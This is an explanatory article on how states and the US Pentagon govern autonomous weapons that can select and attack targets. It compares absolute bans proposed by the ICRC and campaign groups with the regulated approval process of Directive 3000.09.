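# Absolute bans and regulated permission for AI systems that make lethal decisions

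## What a lethal decision by a machine is, and the two ways to govern it

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, identify, select and attack a target without further human intervention. States have discussed these weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs, booby traps and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus. Governments, armies and companies can either forbid a class of autonomous weapons outright or allow it on conditions such as prior review, testing and human approval. The choice depends partly on whether any permission to kill would widen over the years to new targets, places and users, as some supporters of a ban expect.

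### The steps of an attack

Soldiers call the steps of an attack the kill chain. Armed forces divide it in various ways, but it generally has six steps: find an object, identify it, select it as a target, approve the attack, strike, and assess the damage. Machines took over much of the finding and striking long ago. Radar detects aircraft too far away to see, and homing missiles steer themselves to their targets. Software can now also tell a tank from a lorry in a video feed, select targets by rule (for instance, by taking the closest match to a stored profile), and compare pictures from before and after a strike.

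Unlike the other steps, a commander's approval of a particular target has no replacement in a weapon that works alone. The last human decision is the earlier one to switch the weapon on and send it somewhere. A "lethal decision by a machine" means that a program's output, rather than a person's choice about a particular target, determines that the weapon hits it. The phrase doesn't imply that the machine deliberates or intends anything.

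Under remote control, people carry out nearly every step of a strike. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that it takes three to six people to carry out a strike with a single first-person-view drone, a small aircraft whose pilot steers by video from its camera. Besides the pilot, the team includes an operator who watches sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to strike. They all depend on a radio link, and jamming it can make the drone useless, which gives both sides in Ukraine a strong reason to want more autonomy.

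A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets and leaves the decision to attack to a person. One example is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which the US deputy defence secretary made a formal programme in March 2026. It combines intelligence from many sensors into one picture for the staff who choose targets, and a separate weapon carries out the strike.

Human-supervised weapons go further, since they can fire unless someone stops them. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended ships since 1980, can track and shoot at an incoming missile by itself. The Aegis combat system on US warships and the Army's Patriot missile battery also have modes with varying levels of autonomy, according to *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023), an edition of the Pentagon's rules annotated by the man who led the drafting of the first version. By 2015 at least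 30 countries had similar supervised defences, because a fast missile may leave a crew only seconds, too little time to approve each shot.

Fully autonomous weapons arguably date from the early 1990s, when Israel's Harpy, a drone that is itself the munition, could already detect, attack and destroy enemy radars. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article of July 2026, counts the Harpy as arguably autonomous by the Pentagon's technical definition. Radars are easy for such a weapon to find because they transmit signals. It is harder to say whether any army has fielded a weapon that can do the same against less distinctive targets. Ukrainian intelligence called Russia's V2U drone, deployed in February 2025, autonomous, and it can reportedly choose and attack targets without an operator. The CSIS paper contradicts itself on this point. It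 says in one passage that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, though Russia has come closest, and in another that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems". There has been a similar dispute since 2021 over the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya. Some analysts think it attacked retreating fighters with no data link to an operator, but its manufacturer disputes this. Such disputes are hard to settle because a drone's wreckage seldom shows whether a person approved the attack.

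Academic writers sort these arrangements by the person's role. A person "in the loop" must approve each attack, and a person "on the loop" watches and can intervene. When the person is "out of the loop", the weapon acts on its own.

A simplified version of the Harpy is a good test case for rules. Suppose an army authorizes a drone to circle over a fixed area for a fixed time and strike air-defence radars there without further approval. The drone's receiver picks up a transmission, and its software compares the signal with a library of known air-defence radars. If it finds a match, the drone dives at the source. If it finds none before the time runs out, the drone abandons the mission. People chose the kind of target, the area and the period before launch, but nobody chooses which radar the drone hits or when.

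### Two definitions

The Pentagon wrote its definition first, in Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapon systems, which dates from November 2012. The original wording, which the Federation of American Scientists reported that month, referred to a "human operator". The January 2023 revision uses only "operator", which the glossary defines as a person. President Trump ordered a rewrite on 5 June 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

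The other definition comes from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the CCW body that drafts text on autonomous weapons. The group adopted the definition by consensus on 4 September 2026, as part of a longer set of draft bans and conditions. It is not binding law. In November the CCW's members failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty, which Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes to US and Russian opposition.

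| | GGE, September 2026 | Pentagon, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" | a "weapon system" |
| What it can do | "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" | "can select and engage targets" |
| Effect | "in a way that results in loss of life" | any force, lethal or non-lethal |
| Human role | "without intervention by a human being operating the system" | "without further intervention by an operator", once activated |

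The Pentagon's definition depends largely on what it means for a person to have selected a target. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) classes a weapon as semi-autonomous rather than autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. A "fire and forget" missile, which homes by itself on a target that a person has identified, is therefore semi-autonomous, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) classes it that way. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the 2023 text.

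By that test the radar drone is autonomous, because its commander chose a type of target rather than a particular target. The same drone would count as semi-autonomous if the commander had sent it to attack only one specific battery that scouts had located. The distinction can be unclear in practice. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a swarm sent to attack a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is uncertain whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for a mistake.

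The two definitions differ on weapons that could act alone but in practice do not. One example is the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril. It can recognise and track targets and carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop". But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call once the drone has found a possible target. Under the GGE's wording, the Altius looks like an autonomous weapon, because it is *capable* of acting without that call (assuming the strike can kill). Under the Pentagon's, it is arguably semi-autonomous, at least on Just Security's reading, which requires an autonomous weapon to be both able and authorised to select and engage targets on its own. That reading is open to argument, because the Pentagon's word "can" also refers to capability. The classification depends largely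 on whether the drone has a mode in which its users intend it to act alone.

Ship defences produce the opposite mismatch. The Pentagon classes a gun that shoots down missiles as autonomous, even with a supervisor at the console. The GGE's characterisation covers only engagements that result in loss of life, so it would exclude the gun, which ordinarily kills no one. But the same gun may be able to hit a crewed aircraft, which could bring it within the characterisation.

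Networks are the harder problem for both. The definition in the GGE's *Rolling text* (2025) still used the phrase "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on the law blog EJIL: Talk!, explains that this phrase excluded a weather station that feeds data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The group's chair maintains that the new phrase, "operating together", means the same, but Sari doubts it. In a modern network, one sensor may find the target, a second confirm it and any of several weapons strike, with the roles changing from hour to hour. On a literal reading of the new phrase, every part that can contribute might belong to the weapon. The CSIS paper recommends that the United States similarly extend its own definition to any software that can select targets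 and direct force. If Sari is right, the GGE may have partly done the same unintentionally. The border between a decision-support system and an autonomous weapon would then depend on whether a person must still act on the software's output before a weapon fires.

### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law (IHL), the laws of war, covers all these weapons, whether a person or a machine selects the target. *Distinction* requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. *Precaution* requires those who plan or carry out an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to cancel the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. IHL also protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.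 *Out of the loop*, a legal study of autonomous weapons, describes IHL as a balance between military necessity and humanity.

All these duties fall on people, and autonomy changes when people have to carry them out. The commander who launches the radar drone must judge in advance whether a strike would be lawful against every radar that might switch on within the area and the period. The target's status is easier to predict than its surroundings. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) classes military radars, along with tanks and warships, as military objectives "by nature". Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts them with a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. A weapon launched while the troops were aboard might arrive after they had left. A radar rarely changes status like that,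 but its surroundings do change, and a receiver that picks up radar signals will not detect a family sheltering beside the truck. The commander's forecast is more reliable for a shorter period and a smaller, emptier area, so limits on time and place are especially important for these weapons.

The weapons review comes before any of this. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's own rules require legal reviews of new purchases and modifications. A review deals with the weapon and its expected uses, so it cannot settle whether a particular attack is proportionate. Sari adds that if the GGE's definition does cover whole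 networks, states might have to review sensors and software that are not normally considered weapons.

### Prohibition and permission

An absolute prohibition, or bright line, is a rule that forbids a defined kind of system or act in all circumstances. Whoever applies it only has to determine whether the system or act falls in the forbidden class. Neither a good test record nor a convincing argument that the weapon would save lives in a particular battle creates an exception. The ICRC has drafted such a rule against anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which attack people directly. Under this rule, it would be "prohibited in all circumstances" to develop or use an autonomous weapon that is triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, or whose target profile otherwise represents people.

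Regulated permission allows autonomous weapons if their developers and users meet stated conditions. The Pentagon's 2023 directive takes this approach. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented it, told reporters from Breaking Defense and other outlets, "The directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system." Instead, it sets requirements, including senior approval for certain weapons. Officials who apply such rules have to judge matters of degree, such as whether the tests were realistic enough or whether the design leaves commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment". The US mission to the United Nations described that standard in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level varies with the setting.

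The laws of war already use both designs. The rule against deliberately attacking civilians is absolute, while the proportionality rule requires a case-by-case judgment. A ban is not necessarily stricter than regulation, because a ban may cover very little and conditions may be so demanding that hardly any weapon meets them. States can also combine the two in what diplomats call a two-tier approach, banning some autonomous weapons and setting conditions on the rest.

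The radar drone could be allowed under either approach. Its target profile is a radio signal, so it falls outside the ICRC's proposed ban, even though a strike may well kill the radar's crew. Suppose engineers add a heat-sensing camera and a program that lets the drone pursue crew members who run from the truck. The ban would then forbid the drone, however well it performs and however few civilians live nearby, while under regulated permission the new target would be grounds for a new review, and the reviewers may approve it.

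## Absolute prohibition: what would be banned, and on what grounds

A ban on autonomous weapons must define which weapons it covers, which acts it forbids and what exceptions, if any, it allows. Most of the public argument is about which weapons to cover. The list of forbidden acts gets less attention, but it determines how early in a weapon's life the ban applies and whether an army may stockpile the weapon.

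### Acts and exceptions

The ICRC's *Submission on autonomous weapon systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* proposed draft treaty text in March 2024 that would bar states from developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, retaining, transferring or using the forbidden weapons. The rule the ICRC proposed to the GGE in August 2026 mentions only developing and using them. A state that bought such weapons from a country outside the treaty and stored them would break the 2024 version, but under the 2026 version it could argue that it had neither developed nor used them. The 2024 draft would also bind armed groups fighting a civil war on a member state's territory and require members to punish violations by people under their jurisdiction.

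Development is harder to forbid than use, because much of the hardware has other purposes. *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024), a submission by the British advocacy group Article 36, gives the example of an armed drone. The drone is an ordinary remote-controlled weapon when an operator directs it against a specific target, but it becomes part of an autonomous weapon system when a separate computer and sensor send it targets. An inspector who examined only the drone could not tell the difference. Heyns (2013) also noted in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* that civilian and military robots can share the same platforms and that the technology advances in small steps. A ban on development therefore has to cover software, configuration and intended purpose. The ICRC's drafts apply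 both to weapons designed for the forbidden purpose and to weapons merely used for it.

The definitions in an absolute ban can still exclude some weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) does not treat a weapon as autonomous merely because it navigates by itself or locks on to a target that a person has already chosen. If a pilot picked out a soldier on a video feed and let the drone home in alone, none of the ICRC's proposed bans would cover the strike. The GGE's draft of July 2024 also excluded mines, although they meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon because the victim sets them off. Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) pointed out this mismatch but noted that other treaties already deal with mines.

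Drafters also have to stop armies from evading a ban by adding a button that someone presses only as a formality. Under the July 2024 draft, a weapon counted as autonomous even if it needed "nominal human input" after activation. The ICRC would disregard any human action that does not materially affect how the weapon selects or engages targets.

### Four places to draw the line

The widest ban would cover every autonomous weapon. In 2009, Asaro and three colleagues founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which proposed discussing a ban on "armed autonomous unmanned systems" (Asaro, 2012, *On banning autonomous weapon systems*). The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons does not require any AI, so a total ban based on it would forbid mines, the guns that protect ships from missiles, and similar defences on tanks. The main campaigns do not ask for this. Article 36 wants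 a treaty to regulate anti-missile systems such as Israel's Iron Dome without banning them. Their operators can understand what triggers them and control where and for how long they run, and the systems fire at weapons rather than people. Under a total ban, officials would not have to judge how well a person controls a weapon, but much would depend on where they drew the disputed line between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems.

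A narrower ban would cover weapons without meaningful human control. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign that Human Rights Watch helped to found and that includes 270 civil society organisations, proposes this ban in *Our policies*. Its examples include a weapon whose area or running time nobody can limit, and one that could change its own mission without human approval, for instance by adding a new type of target. According to Article 36, control requires users to understand what would trigger the weapon, assess the place where it will operate, and limit its area and duration enough to apply the law. The ban would cover any weapon that users could not control in this way.

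Each of these duties is a matter of degree. A drone might satisfy them for ten minutes over empty sea but fail to over a city for a day. In January 2026 Human Rights Watch asked the GGE for an explicit ban on systems that "inherently lack" human control. Read strictly, that ban would cover few weapons, because few are uncontrollable in every setting. If it also covered weapons that lack control on a particular occasion, officials would have to judge each occasion, and the rule would work much like regulated permission.

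The ICRC would also ban weapons whose workings and effects cannot be understood, predicted and explained. Under its 2024 draft, a user must be able to tell what will make the weapon apply force, and to predict and limit the effects as the law requires. The ICRC compares using a weapon that fails this test to "blind firing". The clearest example is a weapon whose software keeps learning after launch, because it may then strike in circumstances that its user did not foresee. The drones in a complex swarm may also behave together in ways that a commander can predict only as probabilities. A receiver that responds to a few known radar signals would easily meet the ICRC's requirements.

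Much current drone software falls between these cases. Suppose engineers train a neural network to recognise tanks and then freeze it before launch. It will give the same answer to the same image every time, but the engineers may be unable to explain why it mistook a particular lorry for a tank. The ICRC lists weapons that incorporate machine learning among those likely to fall under its proposed ban, which on a broad reading would include this one. Article 36 would first agree on the general rule and then judge each technique against it. The ICRC asks for prediction "with a reasonable degree of certainty" but gives no error rate, so reviewers could reach different verdicts on the same weapon. The GGE's 2026 draft included a related ban that covered only use.

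The fourth proposal, which the ICRC put to the GGE in August 2026, would ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The ban would cover any lethal autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", whether by design or because of how it is used, and any whose target profile "otherwise represents" people. A target profile is the general description, such as a shape or a heat signature, that sensor data must match before the weapon strikes.

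The ICRC gave three reasons. First, it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians and on wounded or surrendering soldiers. Second, police and other security forces might adopt them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort. Third, states and armed groups might acquire or modify them to commit crimes, including terrorism. The GGE's draft had no such ban at the time. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) also criticised this omission that month but still urged states to negotiate from the draft.

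A ban on targeting people is easier to apply than a test of control or predictability, but it has its own borderline cases. A weapon that homes in on a rifle's flash or a mobile phone's signal is detecting an object, but its target is obviously the person holding that object. The words "otherwise represents" probably cover such flashes and signals. A government that wanted the weapon could dispute that, so a treaty would do better to name them.

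The table applies each ban to a ship's gun and to versions of the radar drone.

| | All autonomous weapons | No meaningful human control | Effects not predictable | Aimed at people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that fires only at missiles | Banned | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Radar drone with a fixed area and time | Banned | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Radar drone that can extend its own search area | Banned | Banned | Unclear | Allowed |
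| Radar drone that goes on learning in flight | Banned | Probably banned | Banned | Allowed |
| Drone that hunts the radar's crew by body heat | Banned | Depends on the limits set | Depends on the software | Banned |

### Dignity

Christof Heyns, who wrote the 2013 report as a UN special rapporteur, argued that machines should not have power over human life and death because they "lack morality and mortality", as quoted in JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013). Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013) reports that he called for a moratorium, which he described as a "collective pause". This is less than a permanent ban, despite JURIST's headline.

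Asaro argues that everyone has a right to life, which others may override only under limited conditions. Someone has to judge whether those conditions hold in a particular case, and an automated process cannot make that judgement, even if its output happens to be correct. People therefore have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has determined that the force is morally and legally legitimate "in each and every case". This applies to enemy soldiers as well as civilians. On this view, a soldier whom an army may lawfully kill would still be wronged if nobody had considered whether to kill him.

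Campaigners focus more on what happens to the victim. Stop Killer Robots argues that processing people through sensors reduces them to objects, and it would ban weapons that use sensors to target people, even under human control. The ICRC says that killing by a machine process also undermines the agency of the person using the weapon.

Some opponents of autonomous weapons doubt that the appeal to dignity is enough to justify a ban. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, concludes that these weapons can offend against dignity in several ways but are not unique in this, and advises against relying on dignity alone. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, one of the critics whom Sharkey discusses, doubts that death by an autonomous weapon is more degrading than death by other weapons. Artillery supports their point, because a gun crew that shells a map reference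 may never see the people it kills, and few would say that killing them this way respects their dignity.

Asaro's version has an answer to this, because someone at least decided that shelling that place at that moment was justified. But someone also decides to launch an autonomous weapon. Heyns (2017) accepted that people remain in the wider decision-making loop, while a computer determines whom to use force against and when. The dispute is therefore about how specific the human decision must be. Defenders of the dignity argument must hold that deciding to attack anyone who matches a profile, within some area over the next hour, does not amount to considering any one of those people. That view is reasonable, and it would explain why an hour's delay and an unknown victim matter more than the distance between the gun and the target. It is less clear why bombing a barracks full of unseen soldiers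 would pass the same test. Defenders could also accept Sharkey's point and reply that most states have already banned one similar weapon, the anti-personnel mine. That precedent supports their argument only to a limited extent, since the ICRC attributes the ban mainly to the mines' indiscriminate effects.

### Responsibility

Robert Sparrow made a different argument in a 2007 article, "Killer Robots". In Asaro's summary, there may be no identifiable operator to hold responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, or the weapon may be so unpredictable that blaming the operator would be unfair. The word "autonomous" can suggest that the weapon itself is to blame. Sparrow's later essay *Robots and Respect* distinguishes a minimal sense of autonomy, the ability to do something significant without direct human oversight, from the strongest sense, being a moral agent with free will. Present weapons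 are autonomous only in the minimal sense, so either a person is responsible for a wrongful death or nobody is.

Heyns's report to the UN Human Rights Council considered who could be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, including programmers, manufacturers, commanders, the soldiers who deploy it, and political leaders. Commanders already answer for their subordinates' crimes, but traditionally only if they knew or should have known that a crime was coming and failed to prevent it, or failed to punish it afterwards. A commander may not understand a complex program well enough to be held to that standard. A manufacturer might owe damages, but the victims would have to sue from abroad, often without the money. Heyns wrote that if none of these people can suitably be held responsible, there is a "responsibility vacuum", and that a weapon that makes responsibility impossible should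 be unlawful.

The same report suggests that states could assign responsibility before each use, install recorders, and require a review of the footage after every lethal strike. The ICRC supports a ban, but it also insists that a human always makes the decision to launch and remains accountable for judging whether the attack is lawful. A commander who sends a weapon into a crowded market without checking what might trigger it is at fault, just as with any other weapon.

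These replies reduce the problem without removing it. Suppose a commander takes every reasonable precaution and the weapon still kills a family for reasons nobody could have foreseen. If a soldier had murdered them, he would be guilty even if his commander was not, but a weapon cannot be guilty. Honest mistakes by soldiers can also leave nobody to punish, but the objection is much stronger when a weapon regularly behaves in unexpected ways. The responsibility argument therefore supports a ban on unpredictable weapons better than a ban on all weapons that target people.

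### Performance, and the claim that machines could do better

The practical argument is that present systems cannot reliably tell whom the law protects. The ICRC explains that there is no single agreed way to surrender. France and Belgium treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to negotiate. To a sensor, a soldier who puts down a rifle to raise his hands may look much like one preparing to shoulder it. A wounded soldier can become a protected person within seconds, and might lie unconscious or wave incoherently in pain. An army that used swarms unable to recognise such people could leave no survivors, which may violate the rule against denying quarter.

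Civilians are also difficult to classify because their protection can depend on their intent. Someone who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain keeps a civilian's protection, but someone who steals them to help the enemy loses it while taking part in hostilities, and the two thefts could look identical on camera. Article 36 also warns that biased training data could lead weapons to harm some groups more than others, and doubts that checking the data would be enough to prevent this.

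Poor sensors, which Heyns listed in 2013, are the easiest of these obstacles to overcome with better engineering. Determining a thief's motive is harder, because it may depend on facts that no sensor near the target can detect. The ICRC's case rests on legal reasoning about what the task demands and includes no field trials or error rates. It explains why the task would be hard for a machine, but a commander could not use it to estimate how often a particular weapon would fail, or whether soldiers would fail less.

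The American roboticist Ronald Arkin emphasizes that comparison with soldiers. Heyns's report to the UN Human Rights Council describes Arkin's proposal to build an "ethical governor" into military robots so that they obey the laws of war. The report also sets out the wider case for machines, which would not rape or kill from panic, anger or revenge. A soldier unsure about a stranger may shoot at once to save his own life, while a robot could move closer and fire only if fired upon. It could also record everything it did. On this view, a weapon only has to be better than the people it replaces, who do not always behave well. Some experts think that if such machines complied with the law better than soldiers do, armies might have a duty to use them.

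Heyns thought that whether a weapon could meet the legal standard would depend on the setting. It might do so if it only returned fire on a conventional battlefield, but elsewhere the same weapon might fail to tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes. A good average record would therefore not justify using it everywhere. Heyns also warned that even if machines reduced deaths in each war, total deaths could rise, because governments that risk fewer of their own soldiers may go to war more readily.

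Asaro would rather invest in improving the ethical performance of human decision-makers. This points to a weakness in Arkin's argument, which is most persuasive when it compares a robot with a frightened, unaided soldier. A remote operator could have many of the benefits of better sensors, is in no personal danger, and can still refuse to fire. It is fairer to compare the machine alone with a person using the same software. Arkin's case is stronger if jamming cuts the link to the operator or the attack is too fast for anyone to judge, since the person then adds little or nothing.

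### Why the reason for a ban affects its design

The performance argument supports a ban on use until the evidence improves. If trials showed that the heat-seeking drone recognised surrender and wounds more reliably than infantry do, even against an enemy who tried to deceive it, the argument would no longer justify a ban, at least for that drone in the conditions of the trials. Supporters of the ban would have to find another argument or allow the weapon. The performance argument therefore fits a moratorium with a review date, like the pause that Heyns requested, better than a permanent prohibition. A ban on all development would also be hard to defend on this basis, because it would stop the research that might correct the fault.

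A ban that rests on dignity does not depend on trial results. If it is wrong to let a machine select a person to kill, it remains wrong when the machine makes fewer mistakes. This ground can justify banning development, production and possession, since further research could never make the weapon acceptable. It cannot justify a ban on shooting down unmanned missiles, which does not offend anyone's dignity. The radar drone is a harder case, since a ban on targeting people would still let it kill a crew whom nobody had considered individually. The law already distinguishes between targeting people and targeting objects, for example in its treatment of anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines, but the distinction probably matters less to someone who believes that every victim is owed a human decision.

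The ICRC's proposal uses both kinds of argument. Its statement that lawful use is difficult to imagine is a prediction about realistic combat, and better technology could weaken it. The ethical objection would remain, as would the concern about misuse, which may grow as the weapons improve. A drone that could reliably recognise particular people would be safer for bystanders but also more useful to a government that wanted to assassinate its opponents.

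## Regulated permission: how the United States authorises autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 bans none of the weapons that the ICRC and the campaigners want to outlaw. Under it, the Pentagon could field a drone that targets people by their body heat if senior officials approved it before development and again before it entered service. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a primer for members of Congress, states that US policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to what news reports had suggested.

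One rule in the directive, which comes close to a ban, requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a period and an area that match its commander's intentions, and otherwise to break off or request further input from an operator. Scharre takes this to mean that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon without limits in time and geography. But the directive sets no maximum for either, so a commander who wanted a drone to search a whole province for a week could still satisfy this particular rule.

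### Which weapons need senior approval

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions, unarmed vehicles or munitions that an operator steers by hand. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office presented the revision, explained that the directive excludes cyber weapons because other policies already governed them and the department saw no need to add a requirement.

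All other autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must pass tests and a legal review. Senior approval is an extra requirement, and four kinds of weapon are exempt from it:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which their users intend them to act autonomously
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
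- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of jamming, to equipment

The two defensive exemptions from senior review cover only weapons used against "materiel", the military's term for equipment. They therefore cover a ship's anti-missile gun but not a sentry gun that selects people as targets. An exempt weapon can still kill people, because a crewed aircraft counts as materiel.

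Whether a weapon is exempt depends on how the Pentagon intends to use it, and the office developing the weapon has the most influence over how that intention is described. The 2023 text contains two provisions meant to limit abuse of the exemption. Officials should document why a weapon is exempt before formal development and again before fielding, and commanders may not later use or modify it outside the exemption without senior approval.

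### The two reviews

Three officials must approve a non-exempt weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior US military officer. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who oversees purchasing, replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Any of the three can block a weapon by refusing to sign. A working group of lawyers, testers, AI specialists and military staff advises them but has no vote.

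The first review is required only before formal development, which starts at "Milestone B" (the decision to begin full engineering work) in a major programme and after the preliminary design review in other programmes. Laboratories can therefore research an autonomous weapon and build early prototypes without senior approval. The directive also defines fielding as operational use rather than tests, exercises or experiments, so troops can try out a weapon before the second review.

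At the first review, the three officials must verify that the weapon will let people exercise appropriate judgment, that its attacks will stay within the intended time and area, and that the design and the planned use account for risks to anyone or anything that isn't a target. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review. By the second review, the developers must have tested the weapon under realistic conditions, shown that engineers can reprogramme it quickly if it misbehaves, and prepared training and controls that operators can understand. Lawyers must also have finished their review, and someone must be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings or data that could cause failures.

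The directive requires tests to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts to it. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour that emerges from the system as a whole. If the software changes after the initial operational tests, they must check again that critical safety features still work. The directive contains no error rate that would fail a weapon. It makes the research under secretary responsible for overseeing the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives. Two panels could read the same test report and reasonably disagree about whether the weapon had passed.

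### What "appropriate" human judgment requires

Every weapon under the directive, exempt or not, must let its commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to a 2018 US government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the appropriate level can differ even between functions of the same weapon.

The phrase does not require anyone to approve each target. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a person must assess the setting and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. But in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (June 2026), a Defense Department official says the directive maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. If "in the loop"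 means, as it usually does, that a person approves each target, the official is wrong, because the directive also covers weapons that attack without such approval. The official may have meant only that a person always launches the weapon.

### Waivers

The deputy secretary of defence may waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can request a waiver. The directive doesn't define urgency or set an end date for a waiver. As the directive is worded, a waiver removes only the senior review, so the separate requirements for testing and legal review would still apply.

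Congress has since added a reporting duty. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of each waiver. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, the weapon it covers and how long it should last. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The notice comes only after the deputy secretary has granted the waiver, and the section gives Congress no power to stop it.

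### The radar drone under review

The radar drone would need senior approval because it is autonomous and none of the exemptions covers a weapon that goes out to attack without supervision.

The drone's developers would probably do well at the first review, because they could point to a fixed area, a fixed time and an automatic end to the mission if the drone finds nothing. The risk to non-targets would be harder to address. A civilian airport radar might resemble an entry in the drone's signal library, and an enemy who knew how the drone worked could place a decoy transmitter beside a hospital. Since the tests must assume an enemy who adapts, testing the drone against a few radars on an empty range shouldn't be enough to pass.

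The second review might stall over whether the drone can be recalled after launch. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. If the drone uses AI and flies without a radio link, nobody could call it back. Officials would then have to decide whether its timer and fixed boundary were an adequate substitute, a question the directive doesn't settle.

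If engineers later added the heat-sensing camera so that the drone could chase the radar's crew, the target set and the algorithms would differ substantially from what the officials had approved, so the modified drone would have to pass both reviews again. The reviewers would consider the danger to civilians and to soldiers trying to surrender, but no clause requires them to refuse approval.

The army could also avoid senior review at first by buying the drone as a semi-autonomous weapon, to attack only individual batteries that scouts had already located. A later software update that let the drone hunt for radars by type would trigger the review if whoever ordered the update recognised that it changed the weapon's category and reported it.

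### From the 2012 version to the 2023 version

The Department of Defense's first directive on autonomous weapons, *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2012), required officials to reissue, cancel or recertify it within five years, or it would expire in November 2022. A May 2017 revision, which the department described as administrative, removed the expiry date. The policy stayed in force until the department replaced it in January 2023.

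Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the new version was 24 pages long, up from 15, and added a flowchart and the new working group, but imposed no major new limits on development. Horowitz told reporters that it was "not a major policy change". Scharre's notes on the text show that some changes tightened the policy and others loosened it.

| Clause | 2012 | 2023 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | "Appropriate levels" | The same | None |
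| Purpose of testing | "Ensure" that the weapon works as expected | "Provide sufficient confidence" that it will | Looser |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints | Stricter |
| Changes to an approved weapon | Not spelled out | New review if targets, algorithms, missions or surroundings differ substantially | Stricter |
| Weapons with an optional autonomous mode | Unclear | Senior review, unless another exemption applies | Clearer |
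| Supervised defence of a base | Exempt if the weapon is at the base | Exempt even if the weapon is elsewhere | Looser |
| Supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles | Senior review | Exempt | Looser |
| Paperwork for exempt weapons | None | Officials document the reason | Stricter |
| Request for a waiver | Three officials together | Any one of four | Looser |

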